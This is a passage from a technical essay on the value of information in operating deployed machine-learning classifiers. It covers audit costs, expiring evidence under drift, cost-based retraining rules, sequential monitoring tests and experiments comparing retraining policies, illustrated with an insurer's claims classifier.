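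Straub and colleagues also warn against setting the upper bound too high. Knowing everything in advance, including the heaviest load that will ever strike the structure, would be worth €2.3 million, but no study can reveal a future load. Removing only the epistemic uncertainty would be worth €0.92 million. Similarly, if the insurer knew in advance exactly which claims the classifier would get wrong, it would review only those and save about $18,200 a month. An audit of the error rate can't identify those claims, so the relevant limit remains $6,000.

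Engineers can use the same reasoning to choose which part of a system to test. In *Determining the Bayesian Optimal Sampling Strategy in a Hierarchical System*, a Sandia National Laboratories report, Boggs, Grace and colleagues (2010) used pre-posterior analysis to choose among tests on a system with many components. Engineers should test the components they know least about, because retesting one whose behaviour they already know well won't narrow the estimate of the system's reliability, even if that component varies a lot. The report's basic version treats wrongly accepting the system and wrongly rejecting it as equally bad. The insurer shouldn't weight its errors equally, because automating at the 8% rate wastes $2 a claim and reviewing at the 2% rate wastes only $1.

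Howard made a related complaint in 1966, that Claude Shannon's measure of information depends only on probabilities and ignores consequences. The mistake is still common in AI assistants that ask their users questions. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) criticises methods that pick whichever question reduces uncertainty most and keep asking until the uncertainty falls below a threshold. Such a method may ask about something that makes no difference to the task. The paper proposes a program that lists what the user might mean, simulates the possible answers to a question, and estimates how much better it could act once it had an answer. It asks only if this gain outweighs the bother to the user.

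On household planning tasks, the program satisfied 56–59% of the users' preferences, while an assistant trained specially for the task reached 44% and asked about five times as many questions. Another language model simulated the users, so real people might find the questions more or less tiresome than the cost setting assumes. Still, the comparison supports Howard's point, because the program did better with less evidence by choosing that evidence for its effect on the task.

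### When adjusting is the cheapest way to learn

So far the insurer has bought evidence first and adjusted the system's operation afterwards. In version A it can do both at once by reviewing claims. Reviewing a claim costs $2, only 10 cents more than the expected $1.90 cost of letting the system decide it. Review also produces a label, as long as the insurer records what the classifier would have decided.

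Labelling 100 old claims costs $200 and prevents no errors unless the insurer reopens them. Reviewing 100 of this month's claims also costs $200, but it prevents errors that would have cost an expected $190, so the evidence has a net cost of $10. The insurer can then choose how to handle the remaining 9,900 claims. Its expected total cost for the month is about $13,960, compared with $19,000 for automating everything and $20,000 for reviewing everything.

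Sometimes nobody can act on the labels until the month is over, for instance because the specialists who confirm them meet only once a month. Reviewing every claim in the meantime costs a fixed $20,000, which is $1,000 more than the expected cost of automating. But automating could cost $40,000 if the error rate turns out to be high, so a business that has to pay its bills every month may still choose to review every claim.

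The advantage depends on how close the two costs are. If review cost $3 a claim, a month of full review would cost $11,000 more than automation, and a small audit would be a much better way to learn the rate. The reviewed claims must also be a random sample, not just the ones that are difficult for the classifier.

Nguyen-Hien and colleagues found something similar in their assistant. When a user can correct a wrong answer, the assistant can get the information it needs by acting, so asking a question first often brings no extra benefit. The assistant asked less in that setting without being retrained. This result applies where corrections are easy and mistakes do no lasting damage. It covers an assistant that drafts emails but not one that sends them, because a sent email can't be taken back.

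If the insurer instead suspends the classifier and lets people decide every claim, it pays the same $2 a claim as under full review but learns nothing about the error rate unless it keeps the classifier running in the background. There is still a 70% chance that automation would cost only $1 a claim, so the insurer wastes an expected $7,000 a month until it learns the error rate.

### Separate values for information and action

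Evidence and action can each be useless without the other. Thöns and Kapoor (2019) pointed out in *Value of information and value of decisions* that the original theory classifies analyses by the state of the information (not yet collected, collected or ignored) but does not classify actions in a similar way. They propose measuring the gain from a base scenario to an enhanced one. The gain is a value of information if only the evidence differs, a value of action if only the actions differ, and is attributed to both together if both differ.

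In version A, the base scenario is an insurer that lets the system run and can neither learn the error rate nor review claims:

| What the insurer can do | Expected cost per claim | Gain per month |
|---|---|---|
| Neither learn the rate nor review claims | $1.90 | – |
| Review claims, but not learn the rate | $1.90 | $0 |
| Learn the rate, but not review claims | $1.90 | $0 |
| Learn the rate, then decide whether to review | $1.30 | $6,000 |

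The insurer wouldn't use the option to review without learning the rate, and couldn't act on the rate without the option, so each is worth nothing by itself. Together they are worth $6,000 a month. A monitoring team without the authority to change the system is in the same position as the insurer in the third row, and so is the operator at the NIST workshops who didn't know the plan after an alarm. In version B, the whole saving is a value of action.

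Thöns and Kapoor also consider the possibility that an action doesn't work as intended. Suppose the reviewers catch only 90% of the errors. Reviewing a claim at the 8% error rate then costs $2.40, including the cost of missed errors, and the value of perfect information falls from $6,000 to $4,800 a month. Retraining is far less predictable than human review, so evidence that would lead only to retraining may be worth much less than it seems.

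This accounting assumes that information, unlike an action, changes only the operator's beliefs about the system and not the system itself. Inspecting a bridge doesn't strengthen it, and labelling old claims doesn't make the classifier more accurate. The assumption is less likely to hold for systems that learn, for example if the labels are used in the next round of training.

### The method applied to weld radiographs

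*Is Your Model Risk ALARP?* (Di Francesco, Forest and colleagues, 2025) applies this analysis to a neural network that detects defects in X-ray images of welds. ALARP stands for "as low as reasonably practicable", the British principle that whoever is responsible for a risk must keep reducing it until the cost of going further is out of proportion to the benefit. The network classifies each weld as sound, cracked, porous, or lacking penetration, meaning that the weld metal doesn't reach all the way through the joint.

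They tested the network on 246 images. It classified 2 of 64 cracked welds and 7 of 45 porous welds as sound, and 5 of 77 sound welds as defective. It recognised all 60 welds that lacked penetration.

The study compared three inspection strategies. In the manual strategy, an inspector examines every radiograph for £350. In the automated strategy, only the network classifies the radiographs. In the hybrid strategy, an inspector checks only the radiographs that the network classifies as showing a crack or lack of penetration. The costs include repairs and failures caused by unrepaired defects. A failure from lack of penetration costs about £97,500 on average, and one from a crack costs half that.

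| True state of the weld | Manual | Automated | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | £350 | £93 | £44 |
| Cracked | £1,350 | £3,156 | £3,441 |
| Porous | £850 | £2,424 | £2,283 |
| Lacking penetration | £3,350 | £4,502 | £4,825 |

The hybrid is cheapest for sound welds, and manual inspection is cheapest for welds with any of the three defects. The best strategy for a construction project therefore depends on the share of its welds that are sound. If the three defects are equally common, the hybrid is cheaper than manual inspection when more than about 84.5% of the welds are sound.

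Di Francesco and colleagues then calculated the value of perfect verification, meaning tests that would reveal the network's exact error rates. This value was highest for welds lacking penetration, at up to £5,107 for 100 radiographs. It was zero for sound welds, because knowing more about how the network performs on them wouldn't change the strategy.

Verification is worth most for lack of penetration, the one defect the network never missed, because its true miss rate is still uncertain. The calculation begins as if the network had already put one such weld into each of the four classes, so after 60 correct answers the estimated chance that it passes one as sound is still 1 in 64. Multiplied by £97,500, this comes to about £1,500 a weld, which is more than the difference in cost between the network and the inspector. With these figures, an inspector is worth £350 unless the network misses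 fewer than about 1 in 270. Under the same assumption, it would take about 270 perfect answers to establish such a low rate. The £5,107 comes from the possibility that the network is already good enough to use without an inspector on these welds.

That makes the figure sensitive to a starting assumption that no test image supports or contradicts. The figure also assumes that inspectors never make mistakes, which Di Francesco and colleagues call unrealistic but defend as the hardest standard for the network to meet. If an inspector missed 1 in 100 of the welds lacking penetration, that would add about £945 to the £3,350 cost of manual inspection and close most of the gap. An operator deciding whether to replace the inspectors might do better to test them first.

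The calculation also assumes that the network's error rates stay fixed. Di Francesco and colleagues say that drift can invalidate the assessment and that operators need to monitor for it, but they leave it out of the calculation. If the next batch of welds comes from a different steel or a different X-ray machine, the operator will have paid to learn an error rate that no longer applies.

The most serious limitation for an operator is that the calculation gives a separate value for each true state of the weld. An operator who knew that a weld lacked penetration would repair it without needing the radiograph, but the operator has to choose one strategy for a mixed batch. Averaging the values doesn't solve this, because each is calculated as if the operator could choose a strategy for that defect alone. A usable figure has to start from the mix of welds in the batch. If 95% of the welds are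 sound and the defects are evenly split, the hybrid costs about £217 a weld and manual inspection £425, and only very surprising test results would make an operator choose manual inspection. If about 85% are sound, the two strategies cost almost the same, and a modest test might change the choice. So the same test of the same network could be well worth buying for one construction site and not for another.

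### Keeping options open

The calculations so far compare costs as if the operator could switch between options at any time. The insurer in the previous section could dismiss its reviewers now but would need half a year to replace them. Suppose the labels will reveal the error rate at the end of the month. If the insurer looks only at this month, it should dismiss the reviewers, because automation costs an expected $19,000 and review costs $20,000.

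But there is a 30% chance that the labels will show the 8% error rate. An insurer that had kept its reviewers would then pay $20,000 a month, while one that had dismissed them would pay $40,000 a month for the half year it took to replace them. The difference over that half year is $120,000, so with a 30% chance of avoiding it, keeping the reviewers for one more month is worth $36,000 and costs $1,000. This $36,000 is an option value, the value of still being able to choose after learning something, and it would be zero if no labels were coming.

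In *Decision Flexibility*, Chávez and Shachter (1995) define flexibility as the ability to gain more when missing but knowable information arrives later. An option's brittleness, the opposite, is the average amount by which it falls short of the best option if new information is equally likely to leave the decision maker with any probability. For the insurer, automation falls short by an average of 67 cents a claim and review by 17 cents. Review is much less brittle, although it costs 10 cents more at today's probability of 30%. Chávez and Shachter observe that the most flexible option need not be the one with the highest expected value. The insurer doesn't actually believe that every probability is equally likely, so brittleness alone is a weak argument for review, but a large difference in brittleness is a good reason to avoid locking in the cheaper option.

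They also admit that no such measure covers events nobody has thought of. In their example, someone ferrying missionaries past cannibals plans carefully for a broken oar and a sudden storm, but not for the leak that the boat then springs. They hope only that a plan that adapts well to the uncertainties people have identified will also cope better with others. This is a reason for an operator to keep the old version of a model, and the people who can do the model's job, even when no calculation shows a need for them.

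Irreversible harm strengthens the case for caution. In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher showed that if building on a natural area can't be undone and people will later learn more about its value, building now is worth less than its expected benefit suggests. The builder loses the chance to use that later knowledge, which matters even to someone who doesn't mind risk. The insurer's $50 estimate for a wrong decision may be reasonable if it can reopen the claim and pay, but it is too low if the claim was for urgent treatment and the customer went without. Labels that arrive next month can't help that customer, so the insurer has a reason to review such claims now, even if it would automate the rest while it waits.

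The argument doesn't always favour restricting a system, because waiting can also do permanent harm. Health agencies face this problem when the evidence for a new treatment is promising but thin. They can approve the treatment on condition that research continues, or pay for it only for patients in a study. Immediate approval helps current patients if the treatment works. But once everyone can have it, few may agree to join a trial in which they might not receive it, and the research that would have justified or reversed the approval may never finish. The agency must weigh the benefit to patients who would otherwise wait against the value of the evidence it might lose by approving the treatment now.

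## Deciding while conditions change

The calculations so far used a constant error rate for the insurer's classifier. In practice, the rate can change as customers file different kinds of claims and vendors update their software, so an audit that was accurate in January can be wrong by June. An operator therefore has to judge how long evidence will stay accurate as well as how useful it is now.

### When a passed audit expires

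Suppose the insurer in version A audited 100 claims, found four errors or fewer, and automated. A pass lowers the probability of the 8% error rate from 0.3 to about 0.04. Suppose also that a system with a 2% error rate has a probability of 0.05 each month of turning into one with an 8% rate, and that it never recovers by itself. This monthly probability is the hazard rate. If the insurer collects no more evidence, then after *n* months:

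Probability of the 8% rate = 1 − 0.96 × 0.95ⁿ

| Months since the audit | Probability of the 8% rate | Expected cost of automating a claim |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4% | $1.12 |
| 2 | 13% | $1.40 |
| 4 | 22% | $1.65 |
| 6 | 29% | $1.88 |
| 7 | 33.0% | $1.99 |
| 8 | 36% | $2.09 |

In the eighth month, the probability passes one third, above which review is cheaper. By then the insurer has to audit again or start reviewing.

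A more thorough first audit wouldn't have lasted any longer. Even if the insurer had known for certain that the rate was 2%, the probability of the higher rate would have reached 34% in the eighth month. The hazard rate has a much larger effect on how long the audit lasts. At 0.02 a month it would last until the nineteenth month, and at 0.10 only until the fourth. The hazard rate is often the figure an operator knows least about, because estimating it takes a long record of one system or shorter records of many similar ones.

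The eighth month is the deadline for a new audit, but the best time for one is much earlier. One month after the first audit, another 100 labels would be worth about $1,300 for the following month alone. After four months, they would be worth about $3,600. If labels cost $2 each, 100 of them cost $200, so the insurer should audit every month. The deadline matters more to an operator whose audits are slow or expensive.

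*Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* accounts for expiring evidence with a freshness score that falls exponentially as the latest confirmed labels age. The analyst sets how fast the score falls in each field, faster for fraud than for credit scoring. The insurer can use the hazard rate as the decay rate, because the chance that a 2% system still has its 2% rate shrinks by 5% a month.

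Faster change also makes each audit worth less. Suppose the error rate moves between 2% and 8%, and is high 30% of the time in the long run. If it rises in 3% of the low months and falls in 7% of the high ones, knowing today's rate exactly would save the insurer about $51,000 over the following months. If it changes five times as often, rising in 15% of the low months and falling in 35% of the high ones, the same knowledge would save only about $10,700. Both figures assume that no other evidence arrives. If the labels come a month late, the insurer loses the first $6,000 of either sum, which is 12% of the larger one and more than half of the smaller. Where conditions change quickly, an operator probably does better with small, fast checks than with a thorough one that takes a month.

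### When to retrain

Many teams retrain on a fixed schedule or whenever a drift alarm goes off. Katz (2026), in *Retraining as Approximate Bayesian Inference*, proposes a rule based on costs instead:

Retrain when P(shift) > churn cost / bias cost

P(shift) is the probability that the process generating the data has changed. The churn cost is the loss from a needless retraining, including staff time, computing and the risk of new faults. The bias cost is the loss from leaving the model in place after a shift.

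Katz states the rule without deriving it, but it follows from comparing two expected costs. Let *p* be the probability of a shift, *C* the cost of retraining and *B* the cost of leaving the model unchanged after a shift. Retraining costs *C* whether or not the shift is real. Leaving the model alone costs *B* only if the shift is real, so its expected cost is *pB*. Retraining is cheaper when *pB* > *C*, or *p* > *C*/*B*. The insurer's threshold for human review comes from the same inequality. A needless review adds $1 to the cost of a claim, and automating at the 8% rate adds $3, so review is cheaper when *p* is above one third.

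This derivation assumes that retraining costs the same whether or not the model needed it, but Katz lists the two costs separately. If retraining after a real shift costs *R*, the condition becomes *p* > *C*/(*B* + *C* − *R*), which matches the simple rule only when *R* equals *C*.

The rule also assumes that retraining works. Suppose the insurer has no reviewers, retraining costs $45,000, and a new system will replace the classifier in three months anyway. A shift to the 8% rate would cost an extra $30,000 a month, or $90,000 over the three months, so the insurer should retrain if the probability of a shift is above 50%. But if retraining would remove only half of the extra errors, it would save at most $45,000 and break even only if the shift were certain.

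The rule also compares retraining now only with never retraining, which leaves out waiting. Suppose the probability of a shift is 55% and next month's labels will show whether it is real. Retraining now costs $45,000, and leaving the model alone costs an expected $49,500. Waiting a month and retraining only if the shift is real costs an expected 0.55 × ($30,000 + $45,000) = $41,250. The insurer should therefore wait, even though the inequality favors retraining now.

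In Katz's example, the churn cost is about $1,000 and the bias cost is $500 a day, so Katz concludes that retraining is worthwhile if the model would otherwise stay out of date for more than two days. This threshold is right only if the shift is certain, and it rises to eight days if the probability of a shift is 25%.

The probability in the inequality is hard to estimate. Katz suggests starting from a hazard rate and raising it around product launches, price changes and other events likely to change customers' behaviour. The operator can then fit a small "shadow" model to recent data. If the shadow model does much better than the deployed one, conditions have probably changed. If both do badly, the fault may lie in the data feed or the labels, and retraining won't help.

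Some signs of changing conditions appear well before the outcomes. In one of Katz's examples, a travel company's model has learned that customers make 60% of their bookings at least 30 days ahead. Customers then start booking later, and the share drops to 40%. With 400 bookings at the 30-day mark, the model predicts a total of about 670, when the actual total will be 1,000. The company could see the change in booking dates weeks before the guests arrive.

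Katz, who leads financial data science at Airbnb, offers this as practical advice and reports no experiment. A drift score of 0.6 doesn't mean a 60% chance of a shift unless someone has checked the score against past shifts. Comparing an unchecked score with a ratio of costs makes the decision look more precise than it is.

### Recalibrating or refitting

An operator who suspects a shift can also correct the old model's outputs with a few new labels, which costs much less than fitting a new model. Hoffman, Salerno and colleagues (2025), in *Some models are useful, but when?*, compare this choice to an investor's choice between two assets. A refitted model is like a share with a long price history, since its results vary but the analyst knows roughly by how much. Recalibration is cheaper, but nobody knows how far the old model has decayed and so how well the correction will work. They call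 the first kind of doubt risk and the second ambiguity, and score each option as follows:

Score = −(expected error) − (*λ*/2) × variance from risk − (*θ*/2) × variance from ambiguity

*λ* and *θ* express how much the operator dislikes each kind of doubt. To set them, Hoffman and colleagues raise both until the method would recommend a change less than 5% of the time just after training. The "error" is the squared error in a relationship that researchers estimate from the model's predictions, such as the link between price and electricity demand. The insurer couldn't use the published figures directly because they don't measure the share of wrong decisions.

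One test of the method used electricity data from New South Wales, whose grid joined that of neighbouring Victoria in 1997. The method recommended recalibrating the model before the merger and refitting it afterwards. When the models were used to forecast a large data centre's electricity bill for a month, which came to $33.3 million, the old model was off by about $1.26 million, the recalibrated one by $840,000 and the refitted one by $410,000.

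They also applied the method to Google Flu Trends, which estimated flu cases from search queries and badly overestimated them in the 2012–13 season. With only data from before mid-2011, the method favoured refitting the model under almost every attitude to risk and ambiguity. Google never published its costs, so the researchers assumed them.

The investment analogy fails at the last step. The method calculates how an investor would divide money between the two options, then picks the one with the larger share. An investor may sensibly put most of the money in a steady asset with a lower return, but an operator has to install one model. In the paper's simulation, recalibration had an expected error of 0.092 and refitting 0.073, yet the method chose recalibration because its results varied less. The variances were so small that comparing the two scores directly would have favoured refitting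 at every value of *λ* and *θ* the researchers tried.

Hoffman and colleagues also assume that a refitted model will be about as accurate as the old one was at launch. This assumption fails if the task has become harder. For example, if dishonest claimants learn to write claims that look exactly like honest ones, a new classifier trained on the same forms may do no better than the old one.

### Planning inspections and repairs together

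The insurer will face the same choice again next month, and what it does now affects what it will know then. Engineers who maintain bridges and ports have the same problem, and some model it as a partially observable Markov decision process. It is "partially observable" because the planner sees only imperfect signs of the structure's true condition, and "Markov" because the next condition depends only on the present one and on what the planner does.

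*Value of structural health information in partially observable stochastic environments* (Andriotis, Papakonstantinou and Chatzi, 2019) divides the costs into maintenance, observation and damage. For the insurer, these are the costs of review or retraining, of labels, and of wrong decisions. The planner keeps a belief, which is a probability for each possible condition. It updates the belief first to allow for any change that may have happened since the last update, and then by applying Bayes' theorem to the new observation.

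A month after the passed audit, the first step raises the insurer's probability of the 8% error rate from 4% to 8.8%. If the insurer then audits another 100 claims, five errors would raise the probability to about 20%, and six to about 51%. The insurer should therefore keep automating after five errors, although five would have triggered review in the first audit, when the starting probability was 30%.

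The best plan assigns an action to every belief. If *V*(*b*) is the lowest expected total cost from belief *b* onwards, then:

*V*(*b*) = min over actions of [cost this month + *γ* × average of *V*(next belief)]

The average covers the observations that might follow, and *γ* is a number slightly below 1 that gives later costs less weight. An audit is one of the possible actions, so the plan includes one whenever the expected improvement in later choices is worth more than the cost of the labels. Unlike the retraining inequality, this calculation can also show that waiting is the best choice.

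Andriotis and colleagues prove that extra information never raises the long-run cost of an optimal plan, but they add that it can raise the cost of the simpler plans engineers typically use. Suppose the insurer retrains whenever an audit finds five or more errors. At a true error rate of 2%, the chance of a needless retraining in a given year is 5% with one audit and about 47% with twelve. With twelve audits, the insurer would make worse decisions despite having more information, because its rule ignores the earlier audits.

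To build such a plan, the insurer would need not only error counts but also estimates of how fast the classifier deteriorates and how retraining affects its error rate. A bridge engineer can draw similar estimates from records of other bridges, but an operator with one classifier and two past retrainings would mostly be guessing.

### Tests that hold at every look

Anyone who repeats an ordinary statistical test often enough will get a false alarm, as the twelve audits show. An anytime-valid test is one whose false-alarm guarantee holds however often someone checks the data. A simple version for the classifier works as follows:

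1. The insurer starts a running score at 1.
2. It multiplies the score by 4 for each error it finds and by 0.92/0.98, or about 0.94, for each correct decision, as it did with the odds in the 100-claim audit.
3. It raises an alarm if the score ever reaches 20.

If the true rate is 2%, the score doesn't grow on average, since 0.02 × 4 + 0.98 × (0.92/0.98) = 1. According to Ville's inequality, a score that can't be negative and doesn't grow on average has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20 times its starting value. The insurer can therefore check the score after every claim, and the chance of a false alarm over the whole test is still at most 5%.

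If the true rate is 8%, each label raises the logarithm of the score by an average of 0.08 × ln 4 + 0.92 × ln(0.92/0.98), or about 0.053. The logarithm therefore takes about 57 labels on average to reach the required ln 20, or about 3. This is Wald's approximation, which ignores how far the score overshoots 20. The same calculation gives about 1,350 labels for telling a 3% rate from a 2% one.

The insurer doesn't need that second test, because automation is still cheaper than review at a 3% error rate. It might prefer to test whether the rate is above 4%, where review becomes cheaper. If the true rate is 8%, that test would take about 184 labels.

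The score can also be used to calculate the probability for the decision. Multiplying the prior odds that the rate is 8% by the score gives the new odds. If the insurer starts with a probability of 8.8%, a score of 20 raises it to about 66%, but a score of about 5.2 is enough to raise it past one third. An insurer that waits for the 5% alarm therefore waits too long, given its own costs, though it can tell a regulator exactly how often the test gives false alarms.

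This simple score is slow to detect a failure that starts late. After 100 labels at the 2% rate, its logarithm has typically fallen by 3.4, and the score has to make up that loss before it can reach 20. If the system then fails, detection takes about 120 labels instead of 57. Cao (2026), in *The First-Order Value of Free Covariates in Budgeted Risk Monitoring*, avoids this by resetting the score to 1 before the next label whenever it has fallen below 1. This weakens the guarantee. With an alarm level of *A*, the chance of a false alarm within the first *m* labels is at most *m*/*A*. To cap that chance at 5% for 10,000 labels, the insurer would need an alarm level of 200,000, and detecting the 8% rate would take about 230 labels.

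### Comparing the current error rate with the original one

So far the insurer has known that the original rate was 2%. Most operators have only an estimate, so Podkopaev and Ramdas devised an alarm rule in 2022 that allows for errors in it. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, describe the steps:

1. Before deployment, the operator labels a sample and calculates an upper bound on the original error rate, which is the observed rate plus a margin.
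2. After deployment, the operator labels some cases in every round, averages the error rates of all rounds so far, and subtracts a margin. The result is a lower bound on the true average since deployment. The margin is wide enough for the bound to hold in every round at once with high probability.
3. The operator chooses a tolerance, the increase in errors it is willing to accept.
4. It raises an alarm when the lower bound exceeds the upper bound plus the tolerance.

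If the error rate hasn't risen by more than the tolerance, an alarm can occur only if one of the bounds is wrong, so the chance of a false alarm is at most the sum of the two bounds' chances of being wrong. The rule requires no assumption about how the data change, but it needs independent labels from every round.

The first margin can be large. Suppose the insurer finds 2% errors in 1,000 claims and wants an upper bound that is right 97.5% of the time. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard formula that Zhang and colleagues give as an example, adds 4.3 percentage points, which puts the bound at 6.3%. A jump to 8% would then be hard to detect even with no tolerance. With 10,000 claims, the margin falls to 1.4 points. Other formulas give smaller margins, but none can make up for a very small sample from before deployment.

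Averaging over all rounds also delays the detection of late failures. If the classifier's error rate is 2% for seven months and then jumps to 8%, the average since deployment takes another three and a half months to pass 4%, even if every claim has a label. Zhang and colleagues want to detect lasting decline, and they point to other tests that track the current error rate. An operator worried about sudden failure should use one of those tests.

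### Monitoring with few labels

Prediction-powered risk monitoring, proposed by Zhang and colleagues, needs fewer labels because a second model predicts the correct answers for unlabelled cases. The operator measures the deployed model's error rate against these predictions, then corrects the result with a few true labels. For example, suppose the insurer measures an error rate of 5% on 1,500 unlabelled claims using the second model's predictions. On 100 claims with true labels, the same method finds 6 errors when there are really 8. The insurer therefore adds 2 percentage points and estimates an error rate of 7%.

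Because of the correction, a poor second model makes the estimate less precise but can't bias it. In the experiments, each round had 1 labelled case and 15 unlabelled ones. In a test on images with increasing noise, the true average error passed the limit in round 600. The new method raised an alarm around round 760, and the version that used only true labels raised one around round 800. In a test on a language model answering questions, the error passed the limit in round 280, and the alarms came around rounds 500 and 530. So the second model shortened the delay by about a fifth in the first test and an eighth in the second. The standard setting allowed a 25% chance of a false alarm, and a stricter limit would lengthen the delays.

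The method still needs true labels for a random sample of each round's cases, and customers' disputes don't provide such a sample.

Cao studied how to allocate a fixed labelling budget. If an operator labels every 100th case, a failure that starts just after a label goes unseen for 99 cases. Cao argues that any rule based only on past labels has this kind of delay, in addition to the time needed to collect evidence. A rule that also monitors the inputs can avoid it by labelling very little while the inputs look normal and almost everything once they change. This rule still raises an alarm only if the labels show more errors.

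One of Cao's tests used a model trained on Californian census data to predict people's incomes. The inputs from Washington, DC and South Dakota differed from California's by similar amounts, but the error rate fell from 17.1% to 14.9% in DC and rose to 27.8% in South Dakota. An alarm based only on the change in inputs would have been justified in South Dakota but not in DC.

With a budget of 1% of cases, the input-triggered rule detected harmful shifts in the income test after roughly 1,100 to 2,000 cases on average. The best of three rules that used only labels took about 3.5 times as long with that budget and 12 to 13 times as long with a budget of 0.2%.

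The trigger did badly when the error rate rose but the inputs stayed the same. At the 1% budget, it missed the change in 153 of 500 runs, each 200,000 cases long. A label-only rule missed none and took about 4,900 cases on average to detect the change. A combination of the two also missed none but took about 9,600. When the inputs shifted harmlessly, as in Washington, the trigger used more than 99% of all labels, because the budget limited labelling only while the inputs looked like California's. An operator would need to set a separate cap for when the inputs look different, and accept slower detection when that cap applies.

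Cao's paper is a single-author preprint, and Cao used language models to help develop the proofs, so the theoretical limit needs independent checking. The experiments support the practical advice to use the inputs to decide when to label more, while always reserving some labels to detect changes that don't appear in the inputs.

### Monitoring with late labels or none

Some models adapt to new, unlabeled data while they run. *Monitoring Risks in Test-Time Adaptation* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2025) extends the alarm rule to these models. They compare the average error of all successive versions with the error of the original, using each version's uncertainty in place of the missing labels.

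The method uses 1,000 labelled cases from before deployment to choose the level of uncertainty that best separates the model's errors from its correct answers. Whenever the model adapts, the method chooses the level again using the same cases. It then takes the share of new cases that exceed this level and subtracts the share that exceeded it before deployment although the answer was correct. For example, if 20% of new cases exceed the level, and 3% exceeded it before deployment despite correct answers, at least about 17% of the new answers are probably wrong.

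The monitor works only if false flags haven't become more common, or if any increase is no larger than the number of errors the model fails to flag. If customers start to send blurry forms that the classifier still reads correctly, false flags may jump and the monitor may report errors that don't exist. Schirmer and colleagues found that the condition nearly always held for adapting models, but they checked it against true labels, which an operator without labels can't do.

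The experiments covered four ways of adapting a model on three sets of images, with a 20% limit on false alarms. Under severe image noise, the monitor raised an alarm within 25 steps for every method. It raised no alarm on unchanged images, or on satellite images where the error rate rose but stayed within the tolerance. It also detected a model that had adapted so aggressively that it gave every image the same label. This last result is encouraging because the monitor relies on the failed model's own uncertainty.

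However, uncertainty was a poor guide for models that adapt only their last layer, and the alarm failed under severe shifts until the researchers replaced uncertainty with another measure. When Zhang and colleagues ran the label-free monitor on their noisy images, it raised no alarm. The comparison may be somewhat unfair, because their model didn't adapt, and Schirmer and colleagues had already warned that their way of choosing the level works better for models that do. An operator should still test such a monitor on its own past failures before relying on it.

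*Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* examines the period before labels arrive, using about 590,000 online payments with a fraud rate of 3.5%. The study uses a simple fraud model trained on the first 30 days and simulates label delays of 30 to 180 days. Meanwhile, a monitor tracks the payment records and the model's scores and confidence. It detected every simulated change that affected the inputs, although at least some of these were noise added directly to columns it tracked. It never detected a change that affected only the relation between payments and fraud.

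The paper also scores the evidence from 0 to 1 for how complete, fresh, reliable and representative it is, and treats anything below 0.5 as insufficient. After 60 days without new labels, the score was 0.24 if the relation had changed and 0.42 if nothing had, so even the bank with an unchanged system would have too little evidence. The author chose the weights and cut-offs by judgement, so another bank can't use these figures to work out how many days it has before its own evidence becomes insufficient.

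The insurer can work out its own limit from the hazard rate. If its labels arrive two months late, even perfect results describe the classifier as it was two months ago. With a hazard rate of 0.05 per month, there is about a 10% chance that it has failed since then. With an eight-month delay, that chance would be about 34%, and review would always look cheaper than automation. The insurer would then have to pay specialists to label recent claims or stop deciding claims automatically.

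## Experiments that compare waiting, retraining and rolling back

Researchers compare responses to drift by replaying the same stream of cases under different policies, which are fixed rules for when to act. The cases and their order don't change, so differences in the results come from the policies. An insurer can't do this with live claims, because it can't both retrain its classifier in June and leave it unchanged that month.

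### Retraining on a schedule or on a signal

In *When to Retrain*, Dasari (2026) ran 3,933 such replays. The artificial streams had 10,000 cases, and the relation between inputs and correct answers changed after case 5,000, either suddenly, gradually over 1,000 cases, or back and forth every 1,000 cases. Dasari also applied these patterns to records of network traffic, some of it malicious, and loans, some in default. The model was a simple linear classifier, and every label arrived immediately after the prediction.

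Each policy could retrain at most 5, 10 or 20 times per stream. The periodic policy spread its retrainings evenly. On the artificial data, the error-triggered policy retrained when more than 27% of the last 200 answers were wrong. The third policy used ADWIN, a standard drift detector that raises an alarm when the average errors in older and newer cases differ by more than chance would likely explain. In the main runs, training and deploying a new model took between 11 and 520 cases. During that time, the old model stayed in use and no other retraining could start.

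These are the shares of correct answers after the drift on the artificial streams, with the model frozen between retrainings:

| Policy | Sudden drift | Gradual drift | Recurring drift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Periodic | 70.3% | 71.2% | 56.0% |
| Error-triggered | 61.8% | 61.4% | 60.1% |
| Detector-triggered | 61.4% | 55.2% | 57.8% |
| Never retrain | 48.9% | 50.1% | 52.5% |

The periodic policy used no evidence, yet it clearly beat both reactive policies under sudden and gradual drift. The reactive policies did better only under recurring drift, where a fixed schedule matches the switches only by luck. The error trigger's 4-point lead there could be due to chance, and on the loan data the periodic policy led under recurring drift too.

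The error trigger failed mainly because it reacted to noise. With the shortest delay, it used all its retrainings before the drift, and after a sudden drift the model was correct 49.3% of the time, hardly better than with no retraining. The trigger's 27% threshold explains much of this. The normal error rate was 23.8%, and chance alone typically moves an average over 200 answers by about 3 percentage points, so ordinary fluctuations will often reach 27%. A sudden drift raised an unretrained model's error rate to 51%, so a 35% threshold would probably have ignored most of the noise and still caught that drift. Dasari tried thresholds up to 35% and chose 27% by calibration, so the periodic policy did better partly because the trigger was badly set. But real operators have to calibrate their triggers too, and the same threshold behaved very differently from stream to stream. In one early test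 with five retrainings, the trigger used all five before the drift on two streams and all five after it on a third.

ADWIN, by contrast, retrained too rarely under gradual drift. It used only 30% of its allotted retrainings, because a slow rise in errors never produced a sharp difference between older and newer cases. Dasari judged the policies mainly by accuracy and gave no credit for unused retrainings, which would have some value to an operator who pays for each one.

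Delays also blocked some retraining. A budget of 20 meant one retraining every 500 cases, but at the longest delay in the main runs each retraining took 520 cases, so every second one was skipped and only about 10 took place. An operator can check for this in advance by comparing the retraining interval with the time needed to train and deploy. But the long delay raised the error-triggered policy's accuracy after a sudden drift from 49.3% to 71.7%, because it slowed unnecessary retraining and so left some of the budget for when the drift came.

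### Putting a price on each retraining

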